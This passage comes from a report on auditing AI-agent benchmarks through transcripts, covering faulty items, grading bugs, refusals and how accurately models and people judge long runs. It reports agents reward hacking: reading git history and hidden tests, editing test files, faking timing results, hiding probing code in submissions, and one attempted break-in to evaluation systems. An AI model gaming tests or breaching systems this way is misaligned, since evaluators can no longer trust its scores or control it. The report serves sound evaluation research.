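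SWE-Bench Pro also had the git-history leak. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI examined passing runs and found that Claude Fable 5 had taken a shortcut on 36 of the 49 tasks they compared. Most of the shortcuts they found on the benchmark involved the git history. Among newer models, Fable 5.1 took a shortcut on 4 of 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. Access to the git history and the internet may have differed between the tests, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the models.

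### What runs add to an item audit

Both automated auditors can also use evidence from agents' runs. For ScienceAgentBench, Tu and colleagues gave the auditing models the program an agent had written, its result and the grading log. The table shows how many of the 12 confirmed defects each model identified exactly.

| Auditing model | Item files only | With the agent's program, result and log |
|---|---|---|
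| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 |

The best model's recall rose from 83.3% to 91.7%, a difference of only one defect. The 12 defects came from Tu and colleagues' own audits, so they may leave out faults that this method tends to miss. On BIXBench, where the auditors got only short summaries of the runs, Gemini 3.0 Flash went from finding 11 of the 24 issues to finding 16, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than before. Mohl and colleagues describe the ScienceAgentBench comparison as a test of full transcripts, but the auditors never saw the agents' step-by-step actions, so it is better evidence for checking what agents produce than for reading how they produced it.

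Wang and colleagues did use recorded runs, and on eight benchmarks, adding transcripts and test output raised the share of tasks found to have a major issue by an average of 8.5 percentage points. On average, only 53% of the major issues found with transcripts were also rated major in the audit without them. People fully agreed with 92% of a sample of 25 findings from SWE-bench Verified, which is some evidence that the extra findings were not just false alarms. However, leaked tests and ambiguous descriptions were mainly visible in the item files.

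Even with transcripts, the auditor missed an important loophole. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs for 21 issues that fell within the audit's scope. The auditor identified 14 exactly and three partly. One of the four it missed was that leftover files let agents cheat on a task about repairing a git repository. If none of the recorded runs had used those files, the auditor would have had little reason to notice them from the transcripts.

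Some checks don't need transcripts. Mohl and colleagues considered the checklist's 30 criteria for tasks and outcomes, judged 11 particularly suitable for transcript analysis, and based four scanners on some of those. They excluded eight criteria, including whether the developers specify tool versions, which anyone can check in the item's files.

### How far designers can foresee shortcuts

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark would not need log analysis, but argue that nobody can build one. As tasks get longer and success becomes harder to define, agents will find routes that even careful designers did not expect. SWE-bench Verified supports their argument, since a large and expensive review left a major leak and dozens of faulty tests in place.

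That history is weaker evidence about future benchmarks, because designers now know about the leak. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks and found that the shortcuts fell into a few recurring types. Newer models' shortcuts mostly fit the same types. A designer can delete later commits, block internet access and keep the tests out of reach, then have an agent like BenchJack look for remaining shortcuts. Even if designers can't foresee every shortcut, the ones they miss may be too rare to change a score much.

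The stronger evidence for Kirgis and colleagues' position is that a check can go out of date. Luo and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with the later GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both had passed. Only GPT-5.6 Sol had used a shortcut on 70 of these tasks, and only GPT-5.1 had used one on a single task. A developer who tested the benchmark with GPT-5.1 and saw few shortcuts could easily have concluded that the benchmark was safe.

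Repairs can also fail without anyone noticing. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the commit that contained the answer and confirmed that the original git command no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven new attempts read it. They found this only by running agents on the repaired task and auditing the runs. In a task from another benchmark, they blocked internet access to stop agents from downloading the description of a robot they were supposed to reconstruct. They then ran three new attempts per model, and only one attempt passed, so they also had to check that the agent hadn't cheated and that the task was still solvable.

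Better items also do little about problems that come from the agent, such as refusals or the invented phone number on Apple's form.

Checking tasks and graders can still save a lot of reading. Luo and colleagues tested each repair with a handful of new attempts, far fewer than the thousands of runs a popular benchmark accumulates. They have done this for only three tasks, though, and a new model may find a route that did not appear in those attempts.

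## How much reading trajectories changes the reported results

All three approaches take time or money, and how much is worth spending depends on how wrong the scores are. If false passes inflate a score by half a percentage point, evaluators can reasonably fix the worst items and leave most transcripts unread. They can't reasonably leave them unread if checking the runs doubles the score or cuts it by more than 90%. Published audits include corrections as small and as large as these.

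### Half the items in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues audited the airline part of τ-Bench with runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first searched the scores for items that agents passed less than 5% of the time and items on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. These patterns helped them write a rubric. Two models applied it to the transcripts, and then people checked the results. They found faults in 25 of the 50 items. Nine answer keys conflicted with the airline's policy, eight items had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one item, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

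Their measure was pass^5, the chance that an agent passes an item in all of five independent runs. If the agent attempted an item n times and passed c times, the estimate for that item is

pass^5 = C(c, 5) ÷ C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all items. With five runs, an item counts as 1 if every run passes and as 0 otherwise. With ten runs and nine passes, it counts as 126 ÷ 252, or 0.5, so a single failure halves it.

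Average pass^5 across the 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 items and 40.0% on the 25 that remained. These averages equal 10.4 full passes (50 × 0.208) and 10.0 full passes (25 × 0.400), so the 25 removed items contributed only 0.4 passes, an average of about 1.6% each. Removing 25 items could have raised the average to at most 41.6% (10.4 ÷ 25), so the actual rise was close to the maximum.

A rise like this does not prove that the items were faulty. Deleting the 25 hardest items from a flawless benchmark would also raise the score, and Kirgis and colleagues' first signal was a very low success rate. Their second signal is better evidence. Stronger agents should do better than weaker ones on an item that is merely difficult, so when they do worse, a wrong answer key is a more likely explanation.

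A separate audit also supports most of the correction. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 items, which Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 items, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged. Removing only those 20 would put pass^5 on the remaining 30 items between 33.3% and 34.7%, because the five that only Kirgis and colleagues flagged contributed at most 0.4 passes in total. That is still at least 12 points above the original score.

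Using pass^5 may make the correction look larger than an ordinary pass rate would. An agent that passed an item in 44% of runs would have a pass^5 of only about 1.6% (0.44^5). Agents may therefore have passed some of the removed items fairly often.

The rubric also applied only to failed runs, so the model readers weren't looking for false passes. In 13 of the 25 remaining items, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and an agent that did nothing might pass some of them. The 40.0% figure is a better estimate of how agents do on working items than 20.8%, but it could still overstate their skill at customer service.

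### Grading faults, missing software and refusals

Other repairs have raised scores by smaller amounts. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, overly strict ranges for numerical answers caused a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. They also describe how researchers at Transluce raised the score on InterCode, a hacking benchmark, from 68.6% to 78% by installing Python packages missing from its default setup. An evaluator can correct a grading fault by regrading saved answers, but must run the agent again if software was missing.

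Refusals can lower a score a lot or hardly at all, depending on how they are spread across items. In its study of 6,390 transcripts of hacking exercises, AISI had people read a selection of failed runs, and they noticed refusals. AISI then plotted the length of every transcript. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which AISI calls B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variations on "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

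The published score was the share of exercises that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. If B4 had refused 30% of its attempts at random, the chance of it refusing all ten attempts at a given exercise would have been about six in a million, and the score would barely have changed. But on a stricter measure like pass^5, which requires success on all five of five attempts, an agent that could solve everything but refused 30% of runs at random would score only 17%.

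B4's refusals do not seem to have been random. AISI examined ten exercises that no model had solved, and on seven of them B4 hardly used its command line or Python. AISI concluded that if the model had not attempted a third of the exercises, nobody could say whether it could solve them. B4's score could therefore be too low by up to about 30 points, or by very little if it could not have solved those exercises anyway. New runs with a prompt that B4 accepts would help settle this.

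In transcripts from B5, a newer model from the same developer, a standard refusal phrase appeared 10% of the time and a usage-policy warning 31%. Three other models tended to give up after an initial attempt, declaring the exercise impossible or asking the user for help. Those runs are harder to classify because giving up can be a sign that the agent has run out of ideas, which is a real limit on its ability, but AISI suggests that different prompts might have kept some of these models working.

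### Obstacles on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues looked for causes of failure on several benchmarks. Their main results come from 1,634 of the 21,730 runs, covering 36 combinations of model and scaffold. These runs were on CORE-Bench, AssistantBench (web research) and SciCode (scientific programming). Language models labelled the transcripts, and people checked a sample of the flags.

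In roughly 40% of failed runs, the agent encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. In more than 60% of failures on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer violated an explicit instruction.

Neither percentage estimates how much scores would rise after repairs. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run had at least one failed tool call, even when the agent passed, so an obstacle in a failed run may not have contributed to the failure. Breaking an instruction can also be the agent's own fault. To measure the effect of repairs, an evaluator would have to remove the obstacles and run the agents again.

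Some of the faults clearly affected scores. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. The benchmark's instruction not to guess also led models such as Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold answers even when they had found the right information. But in eight runs the agent found the benchmark's answers online, so correcting all the faults would raise some scores and lower others.

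### How much shortcuts inflate scores

CAISI searched its old transcripts and found that shortcuts had little effect on the results of two of its three benchmarks. It had run five models once on each of 498 items from SWE-bench Verified, so the five false passes by o4-mini mentioned earlier raised that model's score by about 1.0 percentage point. CAISI also found that o3 gained two false passes by reading a newer version of the software, which raised its score by 0.4 points, and that the other three models gained none.

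According to NIST, about 0.3% of all runs on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench passed by cheating. The share was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where several models had used the same few loopholes. The benchmark also has only 15 items, so if a model attempts each item once, one false pass raises its score by almost 7 percentage points.

These percentages are lower bounds. Several models read each transcript, and CAISI reported a detection only if the models' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. People then confirmed every successful case, which removes false alarms but does not recover anything the models missed.

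Attempts to take shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. For example, CAISI found eight instances of o4-mini editing test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the grader restored the original files before scoring. An audit that counted every attempt as a false pass would greatly exaggerate the effect on the score.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 tried to exploit the grader or the task setup in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Such attempts were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that the rates differ partly because agents could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench.

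In one run, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code instead searched the grader's process for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and disabled a step that the timer relied on, so the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. If a benchmark averages scores with no upper limit, even one such run could make the average meaningless, whereas a false pass on a pass-or-fail item can add only one pass.

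METR had designed these tasks to resist cheating and tested them on people and agents, so this is good evidence that checking items beforehand is not enough. It does not show how inaccurate the published scores were, because METR checks for successful exploits and excludes the ones it finds.

AISI also has people review transcripts before it publishes any capability evaluation. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that a model reading the transcripts found cheating attempts by every model tested on AISI's hacking exercises, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published capability results, but acknowledges that this depends on how well the reviewers detect cheating.

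One of AISI's exercises was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. A score of zero on that exercise would be a false fail and would not show the attempted break-in.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

The largest effect on a score comes from METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

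| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Time horizons have doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so the gap equals about 20 months of progress.

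The estimate is so sensitive because few tasks are long enough to test a model like this. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, or about 186 runs on those 31 tasks. If the model passes most of them, the fitted curve never falls to 50% within the range of task lengths, and METR has to extrapolate. Counting some of those passes as failures brings the 50% point back into that range.

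None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with tasks it did not do. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly, which the transcripts cannot show. Leaving the runs out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Fixing the tasks and rerunning the model would be better, but it takes longer, and the model might find another loophole.

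METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Whether the order of agents changes

A correction can be large without changing which agent comes first. On τ-Bench Airline, the removed items contributed almost nothing to the average score, so removing them must have roughly doubled most models' scores. Two agents at 20% and 22% would move to about 40% and 44%. The gap between them would grow from 2 points to about 4, but deleting items that neither agent passes adds no evidence about which one is better.

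When METR revised its task collection, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to exploit or the scoring had errors. Estimates for individual models changed by between −57% and +55%. METR also added 73 new tasks at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the repairs. The seven models with published estimates from both versions stayed in the same order, from GPT-4 at the bottom to Claude Opus 4.5 at the top.

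Decisions unrelated to transcripts can also change these estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours would reduce 50% time horizons by 10–15%, nearly as much as the scoring bug reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's result.

Model rankings are more likely to change when most of the problems come from one agent. If METR had counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, the model would almost certainly have ranked first. Under the usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

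| Correction | Change in scores | Effect on the order of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing faulty items from τ-Bench Airline | Up | Probably small |
| METR's revised task collection | Up for some models, down for others | None among seven models |
| Rerunning B4's refusals in AISI's exercises | Probably up | Could move B4 up |
| Removing shortcuts from CAISI's SWE-bench Verified results | Down by 1.0 point for o4-mini, 0.4 for o3 | Matters only if scores are very close |
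| Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure | Down by more than 95% | Large |

Evaluators also can't correct for shortcuts by subtracting the same amount from every score. AISI found that models differed widely in how often and how they tried to cheat, with no clear relationship to their capability. Luo and colleagues' results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that the difference can be extreme in passing runs too.

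Correcting a single model's score, as with the 17% correction for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, is not enough to re-rank the models. The same strict ranges may have lowered other models' scores just as much, so an evaluator would have to regrade every model's answers before comparing them.

### Which benchmarks people audit

Published audits probably overstate how wrong a typical benchmark is, because people tend to audit results that already seem suspicious. Before Kirgis and colleagues published their audit of τ-Bench Airline, the Amazon team had reported many of the same faults, and Zhu and colleagues had shown that an agent could score well by doing nothing. Audits that find nothing wrong are also less likely to be published.

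The much broader automated audit by Wang and colleagues reported a major issue in a share of tasks about half as large as the share Kirgis and colleagues found in the airline items. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the teams used different definitions and methods.

This objection applies less to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, because Kapoor and colleagues chose benchmarks they considered good measures of the intended abilities. They still found environmental obstacles in about 40% of failures. CAISI searched transcripts it had collected for other purposes, which also reduces the bias, and found much smaller effects on two of its three benchmarks. But CAISI's transcripts came from GPT-5 and models released around the same time or earlier, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that low rates from 2025 may not apply to newer agents.

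Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR makes about 1,000 runs per model, flags suspicious ones using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people review the flagged runs before it calculates a time horizon. It usually publishes the corrected figure, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell how much the review changed it. Evaluators who publish scores from both before and after review, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, let readers measure the effect even when the correction is small.

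## How accurately models and people judge long trajectories

When evaluators correct a score after reading transcripts, any false passes they miss still inflate it, and any honest work they mistake for a shortcut wrongly lowers it. Several teams have measured these errors by having models label transcripts and comparing the labels with people's. Models do well on some questions and badly on others, and the length of the run explains only part of the difference.

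### Four scanners and two models

Mohl and colleagues wrote scanners for four kinds of fault in benchmarks: leaked answers, failing tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and instructions that leave the answer format unclear. They ran each scanner with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tuned the prompts on one set of transcripts, then froze the prompts and tested them on another set. Three of the five benchmarks in the test set were not used for tuning, and neither were the tasks taken from the other two, CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

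People and scanners graded the transcripts on the same scale, where 0 means no evidence of a fault, 1 means ambiguous evidence, 2 means a clear fault that does not seem to affect the validity of the result, and 3 means a clear fault that affects whether runs pass. The accuracy figures count a 2 or a 3 as a flag.

Faults were rare, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The reviewers instead read 742 transcripts, a mix of flagged and unflagged ones from each benchmark, and the team weighted each one to represent the unread transcripts in its group. For unclear answer formats, weighting lowered GPT-5.4's sensitivity from 70% to 25%. People confirmed 20 of these faults, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, but some of the six it missed came from the much larger unflagged group, where each one stood for many transcripts that nobody read.

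| Fault | Model | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Leaked answers | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Guessable tasks | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Guessable tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Tool failures | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
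| Tool failures | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

F1, the combined measure of precision and sensitivity, ranged from 0.14 to 0.74, far below the 0.998 of Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 have the same F1 for detecting leaked answers but make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the leaks, but most of its flags were false alarms. Most of Sonnet 4.6's flags were right, but it missed more than half of the leaks. Counting flags would therefore overstate the number of leaks by about 80% with GPT-5.4 and understate it by about a third with Sonnet 4.6.

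Precision also depends on how common the fault is, so these figures don't carry over to other benchmarks. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 16% of the transcripts without leaks. If only 10 runs in 1,000 contained a leak, it would flag about seven of them and about 158 clean runs, for a precision of 4%.

Some of the estimates are very rough. People confirmed only ten tool failures, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 1.00. Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise the scanners and consider their results a reasonable lower bound. Better prompts and newer models would probably improve the results.

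### Mistakes about the benchmark

Many of the false alarms came from mistakes about the benchmark, even when the model described the agent's actions correctly. In CVE-Bench, for example, the task includes looking for information that a web application is supposed to protect, but the scanners for leaked answers flagged almost every run.

In one transcript from Tau2, a newer version of τ-Bench, the customer-service agent told the simulated customer which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 mistook this for the customer giving the agent information it should have looked up, and graded the transcript 3. Sonnet 4.6 correctly recognised that the agent was speaking to the customer and graded it 0, as did the human reviewer. The transcripts used for tuning had contained no conversations with a user, so nobody had noticed the problem earlier.

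On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 often labelled missing software as a tool failure, even though installing that software is part of the task. Sonnet 4.6 correctly inferred this from the same prompt.

Adding a sentence or two about each benchmark to the scanner's prompt might well have prevented these mistakes. Someone who knows the benchmark has to write those sentences, so a scanner that works on one benchmark is not ready for another until a person has checked some of its flags on the new one.

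### Judging whether a run succeeded

AgentHorizon, the dataset of recorded desktop tasks, tests whether a model can tell success from near-success. Lù and colleagues had people write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other, though it looks just as competent. The recording with a pentagon in place of a triangle is one of these failures.

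Scores are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes that a model accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had the highest score on the hard part of the dataset, 80.9%, and scored 92.6% on the simpler part. The hard part consists of items that three other models often got wrong, so 80.9% is a pessimistic estimate of its accuracy on ordinary runs.

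Models with similar averages can affect a score quite differently. On the hard items, GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the failures but also 28% of the successes, so an audit that relied on it would turn many valid passes into failures. Claude Opus 4.7 was about equally good at rejecting failures and accepting successes, at 77% and 75%. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model that received the screenshots directly, accepted 95% of the successes but also more than half of the failures.

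Opus 4.7 made both kinds of mistake. It accepted a recording in which a person posted a project update to a company-wide Slack channel, although the instruction called for a different audience. It rejected another because the copied code seemed to be in a default folder instead of the one named in the task, although the reviewers and GPT-5.5 judged the task complete.

Unrequested side effects were especially hard to identify. Even GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and cited the side effect as the reason in only 24% of these cases, though it may have rejected others for different reasons.

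Letting models choose which parts of a recording to view helped some and hurt others. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the whole recording at once and 80.9% when it could open the files itself, although it viewed only about 12 screenshots per recording on average. Qwen 3.6 27B's score fell from 77.6% to 70.4% with the same change. In a separate test, however, a model that received only the instruction and the final screenshot did no better than chance.

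These recordings show people who finished a slightly different task. An agent that crashes or keeps repeating the same steps should be much easier to mark as failed, so AgentHorizon provides little evidence about how models judge the most obvious failures.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Models are much worse at finding the step that caused a failure. In TRAIL, an early test from May 2025, Deshpande and colleagues gave models 148 transcripts containing 841 labelled errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the location and the type of the error with only 11% accuracy. That result is now mostly of historical interest. The scoring was also strict, because a model that found the right step but chose the wrong category got no credit.

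In Counsel, Pisupati and colleagues had models flag errors step by step and asked people to rate the flags. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, flagged 430 steps when set to reason at length. People agreed that 84% of them contained an error, but accepted the model's explanation for only 58%. The paper's summary gives higher figures, 88% and 65%, for its strongest judge. With little reasoning, 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's flags were false alarms, compared with 16% when it reasoned at length.

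Counsel measures precision but doesn't show how many errors the models missed. Alibaba's Qwen3 had about the same precision as GPT-OSS-120B with long reasoning, but it correctly located only 216 errors, while GPT-OSS-120B located 362, so Qwen3 must have missed many real errors.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test, with 1,140 failed runs and a median length of 145 steps. A model has to name the root cause, defined as the earliest step to introduce a decisive error that was never repaired. Half of the root causes occur at least 48 steps before the end of the run.

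One of these runs shows why the task is hard. An agent was planning a three-day trip on a budget of $1,200. At step 73, one of its sub-agents recorded the nightly price of a flat as the price for two nights, and it made the same mistake with four other properties in the next four steps. A checking agent approved the budget. Much later, the managing agent found and fixed a separate $100 arithmetic error in the food allowance but did not correct the lodging cost. The flights and lodging in the final plan cost $1,230, before any food. A reader who stopped at the arithmetic error would have found a real mistake, but one the agents had already fixed.

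DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the main model in the tests, identified the exact step where the error occurred in 7.6% of runs when it received the whole transcript in one prompt. The best existing method raised this to 13.2%, and Zhang and colleagues' method, RCTA, raised it to 24.1%. RCTA summarises the run in segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, and then gives the model the original text of those steps and any earlier instructions that might already have contained the error.

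Organising the evidence helped more than using a stronger model. In a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right step in 17% when it read the whole transcript, while the much cheaper DeepSeek model did so in 27% with RCTA. The best combination, RCTA with Kimi K3, reached 31.5%.

The model often chose the wrong step even when the excerpts it received included the right one. In one analysis, the excerpts that RCTA gave DeepSeek included the root cause in 63% of runs, but DeepSeek named the correct step in only 28%. The results also varied when Zhang and colleagues repeated the process on 30 runs, with any two attempts naming the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

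### Whether accuracy falls with length

Zhang and colleagues also divided the runs into five groups by length.

| Steps in the run | Number of runs | Correct step, whole transcript in one prompt | Correct step, RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 23.6% |

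Both methods were most accurate on the shortest runs. Beyond 63 steps, accuracy kept falling, to nearly zero, when the model read everything at once, but stayed roughly level when it used RCTA. This suggests that selecting evidence well can offset much of the effect of length.

The groups also contain different kinds of task, so Zhang and colleagues warn against attributing the differences in the table to length alone. Short runs are mostly web browsing and simulated services, while the longest are mostly programming and travel planning. Comparing runs from the same benchmark is fairer. On VitaBench, which simulates services such as deliveries, RCTA's accuracy was 42% for the third of runs with the least text and 11% for the third with the most. It fell from 50% to 21% on a set of software repairs and hardly changed on a web-browsing benchmark (32% and 31%).

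The number of steps between the root cause and the end of the run had no consistent effect. The amount of text seems to matter more, although harder tasks may simply produce more text.

Length does not seem to explain which successes and failures are hard to judge. The hard recordings in AgentHorizon have a median of 122 steps and the simple ones 118, but GPT-5.5 scored 12 points lower on the hard ones. The difficulty probably comes from how small the violation is.

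The runs in these tests are much shorter than the longest ones evaluators now collect. The longest run in LongRCA Bench has 728 steps, and the longest AgentHorizon recording has 358. Any estimate of how accurately a reader would judge a run with thousands of steps or dozens of sub-agents is therefore a guess.

### How often people agree

People are the reference in all these tests, so it matters how often they agree with each other. The usual measure for two readers is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

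κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two people each label 90% of runs as free of problems, and they agree on 90% of the runs. If they had assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than the 90% suggests.

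People agree well when they check a run against clear criteria. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs, averaging about 60 steps, by agents that operate a computer. Ten graduate researchers audited the runs against each task's list of success criteria. They agreed in up to 98.6% of cases, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.88. The kappa range may also cover judgements other than whether the agent completed the task.

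People agree far less on what caused a failure. For LongRCA Bench, 22 computer-science students labelled the runs, and 294 runs had labels from at least two of them. Pairs of students chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%.

Of the 185 pairs of students that chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other. Two students chose the same step 59% of the time when they blamed the same agent in the system, but only 4% of the time when they blamed different agents, apparently because they had explained the failure differently.

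Some disagreement is probably unavoidable, because a failure doesn't always have one cause. In the travel example, the reference answer is step 73, where the sub-agent first misread a price. But the flat it booked first appears at step 74. A student who chose step 74 would have understood the failure and still have counted as disagreeing.

Training may help annotators agree. In an earlier practice round on 100 other runs, pairs of students agreed on the exact step only 25% of the time. Before release, two experts also settled the remaining disagreements, and the team removed 60 of the 1,200 runs because their causes were unclear or their labels were inadequate.

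The models' results seem better when compared with how often people agree with each other, which is also low. On the 294 runs with several labels, DeepSeek with RCTA matched a randomly chosen student 23.5% of the time, while two students matched each other 40.3% of the time. The model is clearly worse than a student, but by less than a comparison with 100% would suggest.

It is less clear whether people also get worse as runs get longer. The runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, more than twice as many as those in Hu and colleagues' study, but the question was also harder, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. No published study appears to break down human agreement by length.

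People can find it difficult to judge even whether a run succeeded. The AgentHorizon team (Lù and colleagues) started with 850 recordings that their makers had intended as successes. The team discarded 327 because reviewers raised concerns that it could not resolve. It did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed about the rest.

### When people see the model's answer first

Many teams show reviewers a model's labels to save time, as Zhao and colleagues did with their Terminal-Bench runs. Reviewers may then defer to the labels or overlook what the model missed, and either would inflate the agreement between reviewers and the model.

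This effect may be present in Mohl and colleagues' data. Their reviewers could see the scanners' output for the test transcripts but not for the tuning transcripts. Scanners would normally agree less with people on new material than on the transcripts used to tune them, but in seven of the eight combinations of scanner and model, agreement was higher on the test set. (The measure was a form of kappa that penalises large differences on the 0–3 scale more than small ones.) For GPT-5.4 and unclear answer formats, agreement rose from 0.19 on the tuning set to 0.74 on the test set. The two sets contain different benchmarks, so this isn't proof, but the scanners' accuracy on the test set may well be lower than the table suggests.

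For leaked answers, the results without the scanner's output are somewhat less favourable to GPT-5.4. Its sensitivity was 0.53 on the tuning transcripts and 0.70 on the test set. Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity was 0.47 on the tuning transcripts and 0.42 on the test set.

Badave and colleagues had a model and human reviewers judge whether agents had made something up during industrial workflows. The reviewers never saw the model's labels. The model and the reviewers agreed on about 79% of the runs, compared with about 61% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.456. The model flagged 141 of the 153 runs that the reviewers flagged, but also about half of the runs that the reviewers considered clean.

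The three annotators in Counsel agreed quite well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (alpha is another measure of agreement that corrects for chance). But they all rated the same flags and saw the same explanations. They might have agreed much less if each had searched the transcripts for errors alone. The figure also comes from only 15 transcripts.

Less direct help can have a similar effect. The students who labelled LongRCA Bench navigated the runs using summaries written by a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the main model in the tests. The summaries described events without saying what had gone wrong, and the students had to base their labels on the original text. Still, if a summary made an important step sound routine, both the student and the model could have missed it.

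People who label transcripts without seeing the model's output probably miss more faults. Mohl and colleagues' scanners found some that their reviewers would have had great difficulty finding without help. To catch such faults and still get labels the model hasn't influenced, an evaluator could have people label a transcript unaided, then show them the model's answer and record what they change.

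### What no reader can find

Some problems leave no trace in the transcript. Mohl and colleagues tested this by giving agents the correct solution and scanning the transcripts for signs of it. The agents rarely showed clearly that they had the solution. They often did the task honestly anyway, and sometimes failed it with their own solution. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, for example by announcing it, the scanners almost always flagged the run. But real agents seldom announce it.

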